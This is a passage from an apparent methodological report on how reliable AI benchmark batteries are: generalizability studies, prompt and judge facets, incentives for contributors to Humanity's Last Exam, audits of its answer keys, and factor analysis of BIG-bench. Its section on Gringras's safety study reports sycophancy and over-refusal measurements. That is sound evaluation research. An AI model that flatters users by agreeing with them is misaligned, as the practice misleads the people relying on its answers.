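The numerators are the variances of the interactions of models with contributors, with tasks from the same contributor, and with items in the same task. If these are 0.008, 0.020 and 0.20, and each task has 100 items, the error variance for a single task is 0.008 + 0.020 + 0.20/100 = 0.030, the same as before.

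If 24 contributors write one task each, the coefficient for the varied models is still 0.89. If six contributors write four tasks each, it drops to 0.82, and for the close rivals it drops from 0.44 to 0.31. With 24 contributors, doubling the number of items in every task would raise the close rivals' coefficient only from 0.44 to 0.45.

Prompts, answer formats and scoring rules work differently, because one can try the same prompt with every model and every task. With $n_p$ prompts and $n_t$ tasks in total, leaving contributors aside, the error variance is

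$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mtp,e}}{n_t n_p}$$

The middle term, for models that do unusually well or badly with a certain prompt, has no $n_t$ in it. More tasks cannot reduce it. With one prompt and an unlimited number of tasks, the ranking coefficient approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mp}}$$

If the variance of that interaction is 0.002, the limit is 0.83 for the varied models and 0.33 for the close rivals.

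Anand measured such a limit for nine language models acting as judges, which rated answers from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, a single judge would have given a coefficient of only 0.60 even with unlimited questions, because the judges disagreed about which systems were better. The limit rose to 0.80 when Anand kept only the six judges that a researcher would be likely to use today. Different prompt configurations of the same model accounted for 56% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench.

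Changing the scoring rule helped more than adding judges. When four judges chose the better of two answers, the limit for a single judge was 0.99. But an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second, so this method is safe only if the judge sees both orders.

Answer format can affect models in opposite directions. Madaan and colleagues tested models on MMLU in its usual format, where the model picks a letter, and in one where it completes the question with the text of an answer. Their ten small models averaged 25.9% with letters, about what guessing would yield, and 37.5% with text. Meta's much larger Llama 3 70B did better with letters, scoring 78.7% against 60.6%. Across 70 models, the two sets of scores still correlated at 0.92, so the format changed the overall ranking fairly little despite its large effect on scores. But those models varied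 widely in ability, and a correlation of 0.92 across them leaves room for many reversals among models with similar scores.

Each extra facet roughly doubles the number of components to estimate. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed patients with four facets (models, prompt templates, formats and views), which produced 31 effects. Researchers therefore have to choose the facets most likely to change their conclusion.

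### Fixed, random and hidden facets

A facet is random when its levels represent a larger set. Tasks are a random facet of BIG-bench if one wants to know about other tasks that similar volunteers would write. A facet is fixed when its levels are the only ones of interest. If a company will always use the same prompt template, the template is a fixed facet, and a model's special success with it is part of what the company wants to measure.

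Fixing a facet moves its interaction with the models from the error into the universe score, which raises the coefficient. In Kishore's simulated example, three language models rate written texts using four prompts. The ranking coefficient is 0.93 if the three raters represent all capable models, and 0.98 if they are the whole measuring instrument. Both are correct, but 0.98 applies only to rankings by those three raters.

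A study can treat one level of its design as fixed and another as random. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treated two types of writing task as fixed and the tasks within each type as random. The same design would suit HLE, with subjects fixed and questions random.

Facets that never vary are a bigger problem. HLE gives every model the same instruction and uses one judge, so its results can't show how other instructions or judges would have changed the ranking. Any variance due to the choice of instruction or judge is counted as variance between models instead of error.

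Suppose the variance among the close rivals is 0.001 and the variance of their interaction with prompts is 0.002. A G study with a single prompt can't separate the two, so it will estimate the model variance as 0.003. With 24 tasks, it will give a ranking coefficient of 0.71, but the correct figure for a claim about other prompts is 0.24. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) argues that AI researchers routinely hide prompts, judges, scoring methods and temperature (which sets how random the output is) in this way by treating them as implementation details.

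The crowd is also a hidden facet of a crowdsourced battery. A G study could estimate how much models' scores vary between contributors within one crowd, but estimating the effect of the crowd itself would require a second call for tasks.

Two or three levels of a factor are only slightly better than one for estimating its variance. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between the three raters was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore suggests using six to ten prompt wordings, which are easy to write, and treating models as fixed if only a few are available.

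### Language models as raters

Many recent applications of the theory concern language models that rate texts, so the text is the object of measurement and the model is a facet. These applications are relevant to batteries because HLE and many other tests use such raters.

A common check is to run the same rater several times and see whether its scores agree. In Kishore's simulation, their consistency was about 0.93, but the coefficient for generalizing from one rater and one prompt to others was only 0.74. Running that rater five times raised the coefficient to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88. Kishore generated the data from chosen variances, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real rater.

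Kishore also made the simulated raters favor longer texts. None of the coefficients revealed this bias, since raters that share a bias agree with one another. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found a real case of shared bias. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students had learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and much of the rest was common to all the models. Combining the models' ratings made them match student learning less well.

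Readers can also easily attribute a coefficient to the wrong part of the test. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.5223 for verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Verdicts without any scoring errors gave 0.5231, so the low figure came from the answers the model had to judge, not from mistakes in judging them.

HLE's judge probably introduces less error than these raters, because it only checks a short answer against a reference. Battery tasks that require an essay or a plan are more like the cases above.

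### Gringras's study of safety tests

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied generalizability theory to tests of whether models behave safely. Gringras varied conditions that batteries usually hold constant, although none of these tests is a crowdsourced battery.

Six models took four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a third benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench and checks whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones.

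Each model received the questions directly and through three scaffolds (software that organises a model's work). ReAct lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has separate copies work on them and combines the results. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored runs.

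The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in individual results, the choice of model 1.5% and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. Another 1.9% came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. Most of the remaining 77.6% was variation from question to question within the same combination of model, scaffold and benchmark.

Scaffolds account for a small share of the score differences, but they have large effects that partly cancel. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Overall, map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Gringras had used Opus for much of the work of building the evaluation software, and so repeated the analysis without Opus, which reduced the overall effect to 5.6 points.

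Map-reduce often removed the multiple-choice options before the copies of the model saw their parts of the question. In a smaller test on BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for the fifth, Llama 4. Gringras therefore ran a separate experiment on answer format, in which five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words, for a total of 4,400 responses. The experiment added two benchmarks that do not test safety.

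| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Own words | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on the questions about AI, where the difference was not statistically significant. It also changed the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple choice, scoring 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but when the models answered in their own words, Opus led 75.0% to 60.0%.

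These differences do not isolate the effect of format, because two facets, format and scoring method, changed at once. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free responses. The scoring rule can change the results. Gringras found that a simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

For the G study, Gringras treated scaffolds and benchmarks as random and estimated how well average scores across all of them rank the models. Gringras excluded Gemini 3 Pro because it had no valid sycophancy results, which left five models, four scaffold conditions (including direct questioning) and four benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras projected a coefficient of 0.51 for a study with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. If benchmarks were the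 only source of error, tripling their number would by itself raise the coefficient to 0.50, so the extra scaffolds probably contribute little.

Five models give only a rough estimate of how much models vary. Even with exactly known universe scores drawn from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, compared with 0.68 to 1.6 times for 42 models. Gringras computed the interval for the coefficient by repeatedly drawing five models, with replacement, from the original five. A typical draw contains only three or four different models, so this interval is also rough.

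The estimate also varied widely depending on which data Gringras included. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.00 before the exclusions. A method that works with missing results, and so could keep Gemini, gave 0.37. All three intervals included zero and reached at least 0.75.

Gringras concludes that nobody should decide whether to release a model based on one combined safety score. That is sensible advice, since the data are consistent with the score ranking models no better than chance. They are also consistent with a good ranking, so 0.251 does not prove that combined safety scores are unreliable. The projection of 0.51 is just as uncertain, because it comes from the same variance estimates. The findings about map-reduce are much firmer because they concern these particular models and are based on thousands of responses.

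### Evidence from large capability tests

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses a much larger collection of data, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks that test AI agents on jobs such as finding information on websites, reproducing scientific results and serving airline customers. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably each benchmark's scores rank complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, and found reliability coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994. The coefficients for ranking models regardless of scaffold were lower, from 0.148 to 0.841.

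The gap arises because a model that works unusually well with a certain scaffold is part of a better system but may not be a better model. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the models' coefficient by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. This supports one of the main attractions of a crowdsourced battery, the variety of its tasks.

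The exact figures are less certain because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from two scaffolds was 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Still, the method has some outside support. When the researchers compared their estimates of the models' abilities with results on four other agent benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.79, against 0.46 for a simple average of the nine scores. Each comparison involved 6 to 20 models.

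*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for 43% of the variance. Who submitted the model accounted for about 9%, its architecture for 4% and its type of tuning for 2%. The analysis used only one score per benchmark, so it cannot show how much the 23 tasks within BIG-Bench Hard contribute. Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals, so the 4,000 submissions provide far less information about how models vary than 4,000 independently built models would.

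There appears to be no published G study of BIG-bench or HLE. A basic one could use BIG-bench's existing records, but it should compare models of similar size, since small and large ones are easy to tell apart. A G study of HLE would need every model's answer to every question, a label identifying each question's contributor, and new runs with different instructions and judges.

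## How contributors' rewards and acceptance rules shape the tasks

The statistics so far take a battery's tasks as given. Contributors decide what to write, partly based on the rewards offered, and organisers decide what to accept. These decisions affect which subjects the battery covers and how many of its official answers are wrong.

### What contributors earn

BIG-bench offered contributors co-authorship of its paper. Co-authorship matters most to researchers who need publications and very little to a nurse or an accountant. Every contributor gets the same credit, whether a task took a weekend or several months. We should therefore expect many short tasks on subjects that interest academics, and BIG-bench's puzzles and language exercises fit that pattern.

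Organisers who award points toward authorship can give more credit for the kinds of work they need most. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) used such points to build *MMTEB*, a battery of more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. It tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can find texts with similar meanings. Each task consists of a dataset and the code to run models on it, so a contributor could adapt an existing dataset. This makes wide coverage easier, but it favours languages and subjects for which someone has already collected data. For their main multilingual benchmark, the organisers cut an initial 550 tasks to 343 by removing machine-translated datasets, datasets with unclear licences and highly specialised ones.

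HLE offered cash as well as co-authorship. Its $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 questions the organisers judged best and $500 for each of the next 500. According to QMUL, the London university where two of the prize winners work, the organisers invited all contributors to become co-authors. One accepted question was enough, so a second brought only another chance at a prize.

The large prize pool averaged only about $38 for each of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers, so it would have appealed mainly to people who expected to win a top prize or who could write questions quickly. A question that the models answered correctly earned nothing, so contributors had good reason to revise it until the models failed. The organisers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested changes such as adding more answer choices.

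Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put more effort into choosing contributors for *SkillsBench*. Their battery tests AI agents on practical computer work, with and without a "Skill", a folder of instructions and scripts for that kind of job. They built a community of 1,400 people and took on more than 200 task authors after interviewing them about what they would write. They kept 87 of the 400 tasks they received from 142 contributors. A human specialist would need one to four hours for 53 of these 87 tasks, and longer for another 28. Contributors will evidently write long tasks under the right conditions, but the resulting battery is much smaller.

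| Battery | Reward or selection | Makes likely | Discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | Co-authorship | Short tasks on academic interests | Months of work on one task |
| MMTEB | Points toward authorship | Adaptations of existing datasets | Languages without usable data |
| SkillsBench | Interviews and strict selection | Hours-long computer work | Work that software cannot check |
| HLE | Cash and co-authorship | Hard questions with short answers | Questions that models can answer |

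The four projects also differ in subject, date and organisers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of money or credit. The table shows what each arrangement encourages, but other factors may also have influenced the tasks people submitted.

### Tasks that rarely arrive

Long tasks take a lot of resources to run as well as to write. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software under two conditions, with three attempts each, so every task ran 108 times. MMTEB's organisers asked contributors to shrink their datasets before submitting them. Testing one moderately sized model on an earlier English version of the battery had taken up to two days on a powerful graphics processor.

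Physical work is missing from these batteries because contributors submit files. A question can describe a broken pump or show a photograph of one, but no model has to repair it. Even the 14 SkillsBench tasks on industrial and physical systems run entirely in a software environment.

Work that is hard to grade is missing for a different reason. HLE prohibits questions that are open-ended or depend on subjective interpretation, and SkillsBench requires automatic tests that give a definite pass or fail. A contributor can ask for the value of an integral or for a spreadsheet with the correct totals, but can't ask whether a research idea is promising. Experts could grade such work, but they would have to do it again for every new model.

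A public battery also has to exclude some hazardous material, such as the weapons topics that HLE ruled out, because anyone could read it once the test was published. Organisers who want tasks on dangerous abilities have to collect them privately, sometimes by offering bounties.

### HLE's filter and review

Contributors had to try each question on several models before submitting it. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to fail a question that required an exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since that could happen by chance. About 19% of the 70,000 attempts met these conditions.

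In the first round of human review, each question received one to three reviews. Reviewers scored questions against a rubric and suggested improvements, but mostly did not solve them. Phan and colleagues told them they did not need to verify the full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

The rule is understandable, because if an expert needed two hours per question, solving all 13,000 once would take 26,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. But it made the accuracy of each answer depend largely on the person who submitted it. After the release, the organisers offered a bounty for reports of errors and checked each report by hand, consulting the question's author where appropriate.

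### How a difficulty filter collects wrong answers

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and for 50 of them the answer key, which graders treat as correct, is wrong. A model that solves one of these 50 correctly will not match the key, and a model that makes a mistake probably will not either, so nearly all 50 pass the filter.

The other 950 questions are sound. If 20% of them defeat the models, 190 pass. The filter has then accepted 240 questions, and the 50 with wrong keys make up 21% of them, compared with 5% of the submissions. In general, if a share $w$ of submissions have wrong keys and a share $s$ of the sound ones defeat the models, the share of wrong keys among the accepted questions is

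$$\frac{w}{w+(1-w)s}$$

With $w$ held at 5%, the result depends heavily on how good the models are:

| Sound questions that defeat the models | Wrong keys among accepted questions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

Better models solve more of the sound questions but are still marked wrong on questions with wrong answer keys. If the organisers repeated HLE's call for questions today with current models as the filter, and contributors made mistakes at the same rate, a much larger share of the accepted questions would have wrong keys than in the original exam. The same applies to ambiguous questions and questions that omit a necessary assumption.

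Human review can lower the error rate again, but in the example with 240 accepted questions, reviewers would have to find 40 of the 50 wrong keys, without rejecting any sound questions, to bring it back to 5%. Reviewers who spend five minutes on a question designed to be hard for experts are unlikely to find that many.

A high error rate in HLE therefore doesn't mean its contributors were careless. If each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question, wrong answer keys in 3% of them would be enough to account for about 16% of the questions that passed. This is only a rough estimate, because some attempts were probably revisions of the same question.

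### What the audits found

In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own literature-search agent and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of incorrect or misleading answers at about 29%.

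The organisers had audited the questions themselves before the release. They recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and the students, organisers and original authors discussed any apparent errors until they agreed. The first audit revealed common problems, such as answers that depended on rounding. The organisers removed or revised similar questions, then audited a new sample and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. Each sample had 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper and 300 according to the preprint, so the margin of error is about four or five points. After FutureHouse's audit, a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%.

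In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, answer and explanation separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. Where a question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections. In one medical question, for example, the answer key put the cause of a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, in the wrong part of the brainstem. The experts changed it to the midbrain.

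| Audit | Questions | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology, text only | Answers that published research contradicts | About 29% |
| HLE's organisers | Sample of the whole exam | Disagreement remaining after discussion | 15.4% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Disagreement after several reviews | About 18% |
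| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Whether experts could confirm each part | 668 sound, 1,143 repaired, 689 uncertain |

### Why the figures differ

Zhai and colleagues counted a question as sound only if they had positive evidence that it and its answer were correct, so the 689 questions they marked uncertain may include correct ones. Adding these to the 1,143 repaired questions therefore does not show that 73% of HLE is wrong. The researchers limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Questions in the humanities and engineering were often left as uncertain because the researchers could not settle them reliably.

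Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the explanation, and explanations don't affect a model's score. Comparing scores before and after the repairs lets us estimate what share of the text-only items had their question or answer changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those items and 10.0 points on the full text-only set. Since the other items stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 10.0 / 38.0, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%.

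The 26% includes questions with unclear wording or faulty notation as well as those with wrong answer keys. In computer science, notation and formatting accounted for 95% of the faults that the researchers classified in the questions themselves. But GPT-5.2's score rose by ten points after the repairs, so at least a tenth of the questions must have changed from wrong to right for that model. The repairs therefore suggest that between 10% and 26% of the text-only questions had faults that affected scoring, not counting any among the uncertain questions. The organisers' 15.4% falls within that range.

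Models' scores on the full set rose by 7 to 10 points on average after the repairs, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 11. Some of this increase could come from the repair process itself. Models suggested corrections, and questions that strong models consistently failed were more likely to be rechecked. Human experts decided what to change, but they may have leaned toward the models' answers. Having experts solve each question without seeing any model's answer would be a better check.

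The errors also affected comparisons between models. On the revised questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 19.0% to 14.4% before the repairs, but GPT-5.2 led by 52.5% to 48.9% afterwards. Gemini remained ahead on the full set, though its lead fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. Wrong answer keys lower some models' scores more than others' because some models match the wrong answers more often.

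### The organisers' reply

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* argues that FutureHouse's method overstates HLE's error rate. It says that questions need several reviewers and a chance for the author to respond, because one expert may not know about a decisive but obscure paper. In the organisers' review of biology, chemistry and health questions, counting every question with even one dissenting expert would have raised the disagreement rate from 18% to 25%.

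That is good evidence that the review procedure explains much of the gap between the organisers' figure and FutureHouse's. But reviewers who discuss an answer with the author may agree only because they defer to someone who knows the subject better. Even by the organisers' lower figures, experts dispute roughly one answer in six.

The organisers also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory work, so a search of published papers may not confirm the answers. They wanted to test knowledge that is not readily available online, but this leaves outsiders with no independent way to check the answer key. A model that answers from the published literature could be marked wrong for disagreeing with one laboratory's experience, even if that laboratory was mistaken.

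Their third argument is that some multiple-choice questions are meant to be answered with the most plausible option on the list, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be correct without the list. This is a fair objection to an audit that ignores the options, but it is also a reason to put "most plausible" in the question.

The organisers compare their disagreement rate to those of other well-known machine-learning benchmarks and say that medical experts often disagree about complex questions. They plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, to correct errors and add questions. The updates should improve the exam but will make scores from different versions harder to compare.

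### A disadvantage for the models in the filter

Even with perfect answer keys, a difficulty filter biases the test against the models used for filtering. Two equally capable models, A and B, might each answer 500 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, with 350 in common. If organisers keep only the 500 questions that A fails, B can answer 150 of them. B then scores 30% on the new test and A scores zero, though they did equally well on the original questions.

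HLE's multiple-choice questions show how strong this effect can be. They make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each. If they all had exactly five, a program that guessed at random on these and got every other question wrong would average 4.8% on the whole exam. Three of the models used in the filter scored lower: GPT-4o (2.7%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (4.6%). They did worse than random guessing because contributors had selected questions whose wrong options misled them.

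The filter's effect on comparisons with other models is harder to measure. On text-only questions, o1, which was used in the filter, scored 7.8%, while o3-mini, which was not, scored 13.4%. The filter may explain this gap, but o3-mini was also newer and may have been better at HLE's many mathematics questions. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filter either, scored only 8.5%. Filtering with several models from different companies probably reduced the advantage of models left out of the filter, because a question that all the filtering models get wrong is likely to be hard for other models too.

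HLE's filter models score lower on it than they would on equally hard questions chosen without using those models, which makes progress since 2024 look larger. This disadvantage matters less when comparing current models with one another, because most of them came out long after the filter models.

### Unlucky failures

Models do not always give the same answer to the same question. A model that answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time will occasionally fail it during filtering, and the question will enter the exam. Suppose a model tries each of 1,000 questions once. It has a 90% chance of answering each of 600 questions correctly, a 50% chance on each of another 200, and no chance on the last 200. On average, it will fail 60 from the first group, 100 from the second and all 200 from the third, so 360 questions will enter the exam.

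If the same model takes the exam the next day, it will correctly answer about 54 of the first 60 questions and 50 of the next 100. Its score will rise from zero to 29% even though the model has not improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When we select cases because of an extreme result, their next result tends to be closer to the average.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) screened questions by requiring several models to fail them. o1 had to fail every exact-answer question, yet it later scored 8.0% on the finished exam. The organisers attribute such low scores mainly to randomness in the models' answers, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The score could also have been raised by edits made during review and by the rule that let one model answer a multiple-choice question correctly.

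QMUL reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached 38.3% about a year after the first version. Unlucky failures by o1 explain why it scored 8% instead of zero, but they explain little of the further 30-point increase, because o1's 8% already comes from a second attempt. Most of the increase must have other causes, such as better models or exposure to the published questions.

### Selecting on results without requiring failure

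SkillsBench has a similar problem, but it affects the measured benefit of Skills rather than difficulty. The benchmark measures how much Skills help agents, and on average they raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. But Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which they could not measure a difference between working with and without a Skill, so tasks where Skills made no difference were less likely to enter the average. If such tasks made up a fifth of an unselected battery, and the gain on the rest were 16.6 points, the average gain would be 13.3 points. The reported gain is a reasonable estimate for the accepted tasks, but probably too high for practical computer work in general.

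MMTEB's organisers used model results more cautiously. They ran two small embedding models on every submitted task and looked more closely if the scores were within 2% of chance, nearly perfect, or about the same for both models. At least one main contributor reviewed each task, and where possible the organisers consulted someone who knew the language. They looked for faulty code and poor data. A task that both models failed could stay if it was simply hard.

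MMTEB thus treated a low score as a reason to check a task, whereas HLE required a low score before accepting a question. MMTEB's approach does not favour wrong answer keys and may remove some, but it cannot guarantee a hard test, which was HLE's main purpose. BIG-Bench Hard and its successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, also used models' low scores to make their tests difficult.

Organisers can make a hard test with far fewer errors if they keep the filter and pay a second expert to solve each finalist question without seeing the answer key. At two hours per question and $50 an hour, this would have taken 5,000 hours and cost $250,000 for HLE's 2,500 questions, half of what the organisers set aside for prizes. They would have needed more money for third opinions when the second expert and the question's author disagreed, and they might have struggled to find qualified experts in some specialties.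 But spending part of the prize money on these checks would probably have produced a better exam.

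## How much separate information hundreds of tasks carry

A battery of 204 tasks provides fewer than 204 independent pieces of information about a model. Models that are good at counting objects are usually good at parsing logical formulas too, so an evaluator can roughly predict a model's logic score from its counting score. The more the tasks overlap in this way, the fewer of them an evaluator needs, and the more tempting it is to say that they all measure one ability.

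### Factor analysis, with models as test-takers

Psychologists study such overlaps with factor analysis. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones, and proposed that a single dimension, general intelligence, explained the correlations. AI researchers use the same method, with models as the test-takers and tasks as the questions.

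Put each task's scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across models. With one factor, the score of model $m$ on task $t$ is

$$z_{mt} = \lambda_t f_m + u_{mt}$$

Here $f_m$ is the model's position on the factor, and the loading $\lambda_t$ is how strongly the task reflects that factor. The last term covers chance and whatever is specific to the task. If the last terms are uncorrelated between tasks, the correlation between any two tasks is the product of their loadings.

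Suppose arithmetic, logic and sarcasm tasks share a single factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Multiplying the loadings gives correlations of 0.72 between arithmetic and logic, 0.45 between arithmetic and sarcasm, and 0.40 between logic and sarcasm. Researchers see only the correlations and have to infer the loadings from them. For arithmetic, 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 gives 0.81, the square of its loading, so the factor accounts for 81% of the variance in arithmetic scores. The same calculation gives only 25% for sarcasm.

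One factor rarely reproduces every correlation between tasks in a large set, so researchers add more. They can then rotate the factors into a different set that fits the data equally well, which means factor names such as "reasoning" or "comprehension" are interpretations.

A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for most of the correlation among task scores. It describes differences among the models tested, so a task that every model fails equally has no influence on it. It need not correspond to anything inside a model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical regularity from the claim that a single capacity causes it. A general factor may summarise how scores vary together without causing the pattern, just as a stock-market index summarises how hundreds of prices move together without causing them to move.

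### How far one BIG-bench score predicts another

The BIG-bench records that Ye and colleagues collected cover six model families and 313 subtasks from 134 tasks. Their best predictor was a small neural network given the model's family and size, the subtask and the number of worked examples. It explained over 95% of the variance in randomly selected test scores, and 86% in a harder test on whole blocks of families and subtasks.

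Much of that success requires no knowledge of how tasks are related. A simple baseline, which adds a model's general level to a task's easiness, explained 71% of the variance in the random test and 62% in the harder one. Generalizability theory calls the rest interaction and error. The network explained about 83% of this remainder in the random test and 63% in the harder one, which means that many of the models' particular strengths and weaknesses follow patterns.

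Ye and colleagues found that predictions were best when the training data included a similar subtask or a related family. One task often has several subtasks, such as addition and subtraction with different numbers of digits, and three of the six families are variants of Google's BIG-G. Even in the harder test, the network's training data included other families' results on the held-out subtasks and the held-out families' results on other subtasks. The researchers also ignored which subtasks belonged to the same task when splitting the data, so closely related subtasks could end up in both the training and test sets. The 86% therefore measures how well one can fill gaps in an existing table of results. The figure would probably be lower for a new kind of task.

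Predictions can also explain much of the variance in scores and still compare models poorly. In the harder test, the average Kendall rank correlation between predicted and actual scores within a subtask was only 0.42, which means the network put two results in the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network was much better at predicting which subtasks were easy than at predicting which model would do better on a given subtask.

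### Eight subtasks in place of twenty-four

Ye and colleagues then looked for a small set of subtasks that could predict a new model family's scores on all the others. They drew 5,000 random sets of each size, kept the best, and tested it on a model family not used in the search. Eight well-chosen subtasks predicted the rest about as well as the 24 that they counted in BIG-Bench Hard. The eight included physics, four-digit multiplication, keeping track of a chess game and forming past tenses. Sixteen subtasks picked at random did about as well.

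BIG-Bench Hard sometimes ranked models in the wrong order. Predictions based on it showed a two-billion-parameter BIG-G model beating a version of GPT-3 on 20.1% of subtasks, losing on 9.8% and tying on the rest. In the full results, BIG-G won on 14.3% and lost on 30.4%. A better-chosen set of 24 subtasks ranked the two correctly. The difficulty filter is a likely reason for the error. BIG-Bench Hard includes only tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, and small models may all score near chance on such tasks, which makes the models hard to tell apart. BIG-Bench Hard was meant to test the strongest models, so this is a fault only when someone uses it to stand in for all of BIG-bench.

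Ye and colleagues sorted the subtasks into clusters of similar ones and took one from the middle of each cluster. The resulting sets did as well as the best of the 5,000 random sets, or better. An organiser who can run only a few tasks should therefore choose varied ones instead of the hardest.

Benchmark scores for newer models are similarly redundant. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compiled published scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23% of the possible scores were available. Two numbers per model described most of the variation. Scores on five benchmarks, including HLE, predicted the remaining scores with a median error of 3.93 points. Half the predictions were off by more than that, which is too imprecise to rank closely matched models on a particular benchmark.

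*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 11 tables of results, but also points out that a benchmark unlike all the others cannot predict results on any of them. An evaluator who chooses benchmarks by how well they predict the rest has little reason to include that one, even though no other benchmark could replace it.

### Two studies of the dominant factor

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Every pair of subtasks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.64. The highest correlation, 0.93, was between two subtasks that involve picking facts out of structured lists, one about penguins and one about coloured objects. The lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying.

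In a five-factor model, the first factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. AI models' scores on this factor were related to their number of parameters ($R^2$ = 0.47). Kearns concludes that the factor is mostly a stand-in for size and that earlier researchers were wrong to treat such a factor as a general ability.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Kearns added model size to the analysis and replaced each score with its logit, after allowing for guessing. The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so that (ignoring guessing) a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost twice as much as one from 50% to 60%. With both changes, the first factor's share fell to 41%, and a second factor had 36%. With the logit alone, the shares were 41% and 37%, so the change of scale split the dominant factor and adding size made almost no further difference.

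An ability that correlates with model size can still be real, since larger models may be better at most things. Removing the effect of size from each subtask's scores lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so a model that did better than others of its size on one subtask still tended to do better on the rest.

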